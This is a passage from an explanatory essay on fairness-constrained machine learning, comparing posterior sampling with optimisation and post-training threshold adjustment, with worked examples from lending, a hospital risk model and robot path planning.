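| 0.2 | 49.8 | 0.3 | 49.8 | 15.00 |

Lowering the sampler's temperature eliminates B, the best single model that meets the limit, and leaves the even mixture of A and C that the reductions approach also finds. Half of the draws from that mixture have twice the permitted gap. A developer who needs one feasible model therefore cannot get it by sampling at a low temperature, unless a richer model class contains a better one. If the class included the fourth model imagined earlier (14% errors and a gap of 5 points), the sampler would pick it in 98.7% of draws at a temperature of 0.2.

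Temperature also determines how precise the multiplier has to be. In the three-model example, the odds of A against C are $e^{10(1-\lambda)/\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is 1.01 instead of 1, a sampler at $\beta = 1$ still picks A in about 47% of the draws that land on A or C. At $\beta = 0.01$ it picks A about once in 22,000 draws, and the average gap falls to almost zero. So a fixed weight can work well for sampling and fail for optimisation on the same set of models.

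### What an accurate posterior costs

A Langevin chain mixes more slowly when the models between one group of good models and the next are worse. If the log probability falls by $h$ along the easiest route between the groups, the wait for a crossing grows roughly like $e^h$, so increasing $h$ from 5 to 15 makes the wait about 22,000 times longer. Halving the temperature doubles the fall in the loss term, so cooling a sampler to make it behave like an optimiser also slows its mixing.

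*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to sample a neural network's posterior accurately. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the parameters a random push and lets them coast across the loss surface for many steps before recording a draw. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, each draw took 70,248 gradient computations over the whole training set. Three chains of 290 draws therefore required over 60 million passes through the data, run on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Discarding the first 50 draws from each chain left 720 usable draws.

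Even then, the chains mixed only partly. Izmailov and colleagues compared the spread of all the chains together with the spread within each. The ratio, which is close to 1 when chains mix well, was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some individual weights. Poor mixing in the weights matters less than poor mixing in the predictions, because different weights can make the same predictions. Izmailov and colleagues also acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out that every chain missed an important region.

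They then used these draws as a reference for cheaper methods:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same answer as the reference (%) | Probability assigned differently (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 70.9 |
| Langevin with random batches | 89.3 | 91.5 | 11.0 | 78.8 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 11.5 | 77.0 |
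| Gaussian approximation | 86.5 | 88.8 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 19.0 | 71.0 |

(The agreement figures in the top row compare one Hamiltonian chain with the other two.)

The Langevin method estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. In the main image tests it made 10,000 passes through the data, about one six-thousandth of the reference computation, and was nearly as accurate. But random batches add noise that the algorithm does not correct, so it samples from a somewhat different distribution from the intended one, which accuracy alone would not reveal. The Gaussian approximation is biased in a different way, because it describes only one peak of the distribution and misses other groups of good models.

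For constrained sampling, these errors affect the uncertainty estimate more than compliance with the requirement, since a chain can meet an average limit without exploring the whole posterior. The developer then has models that meet the limit on average but whose spread is a poor measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data. Training several networks with a constrained optimiser and different random starts may then be just as informative, and each network can be tested separately.

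The last column of the table shows a risk for safety work, because the most accurate posterior gave the least accurate predictions on corrupted images. At high levels of corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made predictions more robust to this corruption. They otherwise saw little need to lower it, and attributed most of the benefit reported in earlier work to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

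Izmailov and colleagues called their method impractical for most realistic uses and hoped it would help others develop methods that need less computation. The constrained samplers of 2025 and 2026 described earlier have not provided such a method, because the landing chains were too short to explore a network's posterior and Hadou and colleagues did not sample network weights.

### Random decisions and arbitrary ones

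Suppose a bank draws a new model for each applicant, and 60% of the sampled models would approve a particular application. Two people who submit identical copies of that application then get the same decision only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A rejected applicant can reasonably object that nothing about them explains the difference.

An optimised model would give both applicants the same answer, but chance may still have determined that answer. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) studies how much classifiers disagree when their training examples change, using a measure called self-consistency, which is based on the variance between the models' predictions. The models are trained by ordinary optimisation, which the paper describes as the standard tool in fairness research, although it notes that sampling would also be possible. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024),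 a longer work that includes the same research, reports that for some people the variance is so large that the decision is effectively arbitrary.

If a bank trains a single model, its decisions still depend partly on chance, because chance affected which data it collected. The bank applies that model to everyone, so identical applicants get identical answers. This is an advantage, but neither the bank nor the applicants can see which answers a slightly different dataset would have reversed.

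Sampling can reveal these cases without making anyone's decision random. The bank can store 50 draws, average their predicted probabilities and apply a fixed threshold, so that the same file always gets the same answer. Where the draws disagree, it can refer the file to a person. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* proposes a similar remedy, an ensemble that abstains when its classification would be arbitrary. The bank has to compute 50 predictions per applicant, and it has to measure fairness on the final decisions, because a limit on the individual draws does not guarantee that the final decisions meet it.

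Randomness has a better defence when a good is too scarce for everyone with an equal claim. If two patients need the last bed on a ward and nothing relevant separates them, a coin toss gives each a 50% chance, whereas a fixed rule based on an irrelevant detail in their records gives one of them no chance. The argument is stronger when many institutions make the same decision. If five employers use the same model and it rejects a candidate, all five reject them. If each employer independently draws its own model and 40% of the models would accept the candidate, the chance of at least one acceptance is 92%.

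Drawing a model at random is usually a poor substitute for a lottery, though. A fair lottery gives equal odds to people with equal claims. When a bank draws between models A and C, an applicant's odds are 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether neither, one or both would approve them. A 50% chance is defensible if the models disagree because the data cannot show who will repay, but much harder to defend if they disagree because A favours men. Unlike a hospital short of beds, a bank can usually lend to everyone it expects to repay, so refusing one applicant at random does not free a loan for another. An institution that wants a lottery should score everyone with the same model and draw lots openly among people whose scores are too close to separate.

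### Adjusting the thresholds after training

A developer can enforce limits on group error rates more simply than by optimising or sampling under a constraint. The developer trains the most accurate model available, ignoring fairness, then sets a separate approval threshold for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether more elaborate methods improve on this.

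The study trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Its main experiments used five prediction tasks from the census data that Ding and colleagues published to replace the Adult dataset, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. On each task, it compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 settings for each combination. The fairness methods included the reductions approach and others that alter the training data or the training algorithm. The study measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two racial groups in true positive rates or false positive rates.

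Cruz and Hardt's comparison is fairer than most for two reasons. Earlier studies often adjusted thresholds until the error rates were exactly equal, then compared the result with methods that had left a gap. Cruz and Hardt instead calculated the best thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of 1 percentage point. They also allowed for differences between the underlying models, because a fairness method can look good simply by starting from a better model. They "unprocessed" each fair model by choosing the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible without any fairness limit, then adjusted the thresholds of the single most accurate model.

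In every case, that one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Adjusting thresholds also requires no retraining, whereas the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as its underlying gradient boosting model (a model that combines many small decision trees).

Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation in some of these methods may lead to better predictions. In that case, the gain comes from better scores, and the thresholds can still enforce the limit.

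The result has a theoretical explanation, because Hardt and colleagues had proved that adjusting thresholds is close to optimal when the model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. Gradient boosting probably comes near this on tables of census data. Counterexamples exist for other measures of loss, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. None of their 20 combinations sampled from a constrained posterior. But their result suggests that a sampler would have to produce better scores to justify its extra computation, for instance by averaging many draws, and on all five tasks models based on gradient boosting produced the best scores.

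The method has limits that more data will not remove. The developer must know each person's group when making the decision, and the law may forbid using that information. Thresholds can change who gets approved, but they cannot keep a drug dose within a range or make a prediction rise with a patient's blood pressure.

Requiring exact equality between groups can also reintroduce randomness. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a model approves 75% of the men who would repay but only 60% of the women. To lower the figure for men to 60% without changing their false positive rate, the bank could ignore the scores of 23% of the men and approve one in ten of those at random. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, allowing a gap of 5 points makes such randomisation unnecessary.

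### A lender, a hospital and a robot

Suppose a lender has a large table of past loans and must keep differences in error rates between groups below 5 points. If it may use the protected attribute in its decisions, the evidence favours an unconstrained gradient boosting model with adjusted thresholds. If it may use the attribute only in training, constrained optimisation fits better, because the finished model can make decisions without it. The lender should look for a single model that meets the limit before accepting a mixture of models, since each applicant gets one decision.

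A constrained sampler could also use the attribute only in training, but it offers this lender less. With hundreds of thousands of past loans, the posterior of a simple model is narrow, so most draws give the same decisions. With a large network, the draws may not represent the posterior. Retraining the model on different subsets of the loans can find applicants whose decisions are arbitrary with less computation. The lender needs a held-out test whichever method it chooses.

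Suppose a hospital with records of only a few hundred patients wants to predict a complication, and its doctors insist that the predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure rises. A patient may have an average predicted risk of 20% because every plausible model gives about 20%, or because half of them give 2% and half give 38%. In the second case, a further test may be more useful than immediate treatment. Posterior draws would distinguish these two cases, but a single optimised model would not. A long sampling run is feasible for a logistic regression with a few dozen parameters.

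The hospital should average the sampled models' scores for each patient, so that the same patient always gets the same score, and also report their spread. Monotonicity suits this use because if no sampled model's score falls as blood pressure rises, the average that the doctor sees doesn't fall either.

One way to enforce this limit is to use a prior that favours monotonic models and then reject any draws that still violate the limit. Both steps can be necessary. In one test in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), no draw from an ordinary Bayesian network met the constraint, but rejection worked well once the prior took the constraint into account. The prior need not be strict. With the strength-10 prior from the earlier Gaussian example, rejection would take about 1.75 attempts per compliant draw. Because that prior treats all compliant models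 equally, the surviving draws have exactly the right distribution. If the hospital later changes its equipment or its patients, however, the results on corrupted images are a reason not to rely on the spread of the draws.

In robot planning, the samples are paths rather than models. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. An optimiser returns one path, so the robot has to plan again if somebody steps into it, whereas a sampler can offer both routes. *BayesFP* (2026) describes a sampling planner that starts from a pretrained generative model and reweights its trajectories by cost and constraint violations. The paper presents being able to represent several distinct solutions as a main advantage of treating the constrained problem as sampling.

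In robot path planning, averaging the sampled paths would be dangerous, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right goes through it. The robot must therefore follow a single sampled path. No one is entitled to have the robot take the same path as last time, so the objection to random decisions does not apply, but every path has to be safe. The formula in *BayesFP* adds violations to the cost with fixed weights, which does not exclude unsafe paths, so the planner still has to check each path and reject those that fail. When safe paths are so rare that most samples fail, the planner can use the best sample as the starting point for a constrained optimiser and check the result before the robot moves.
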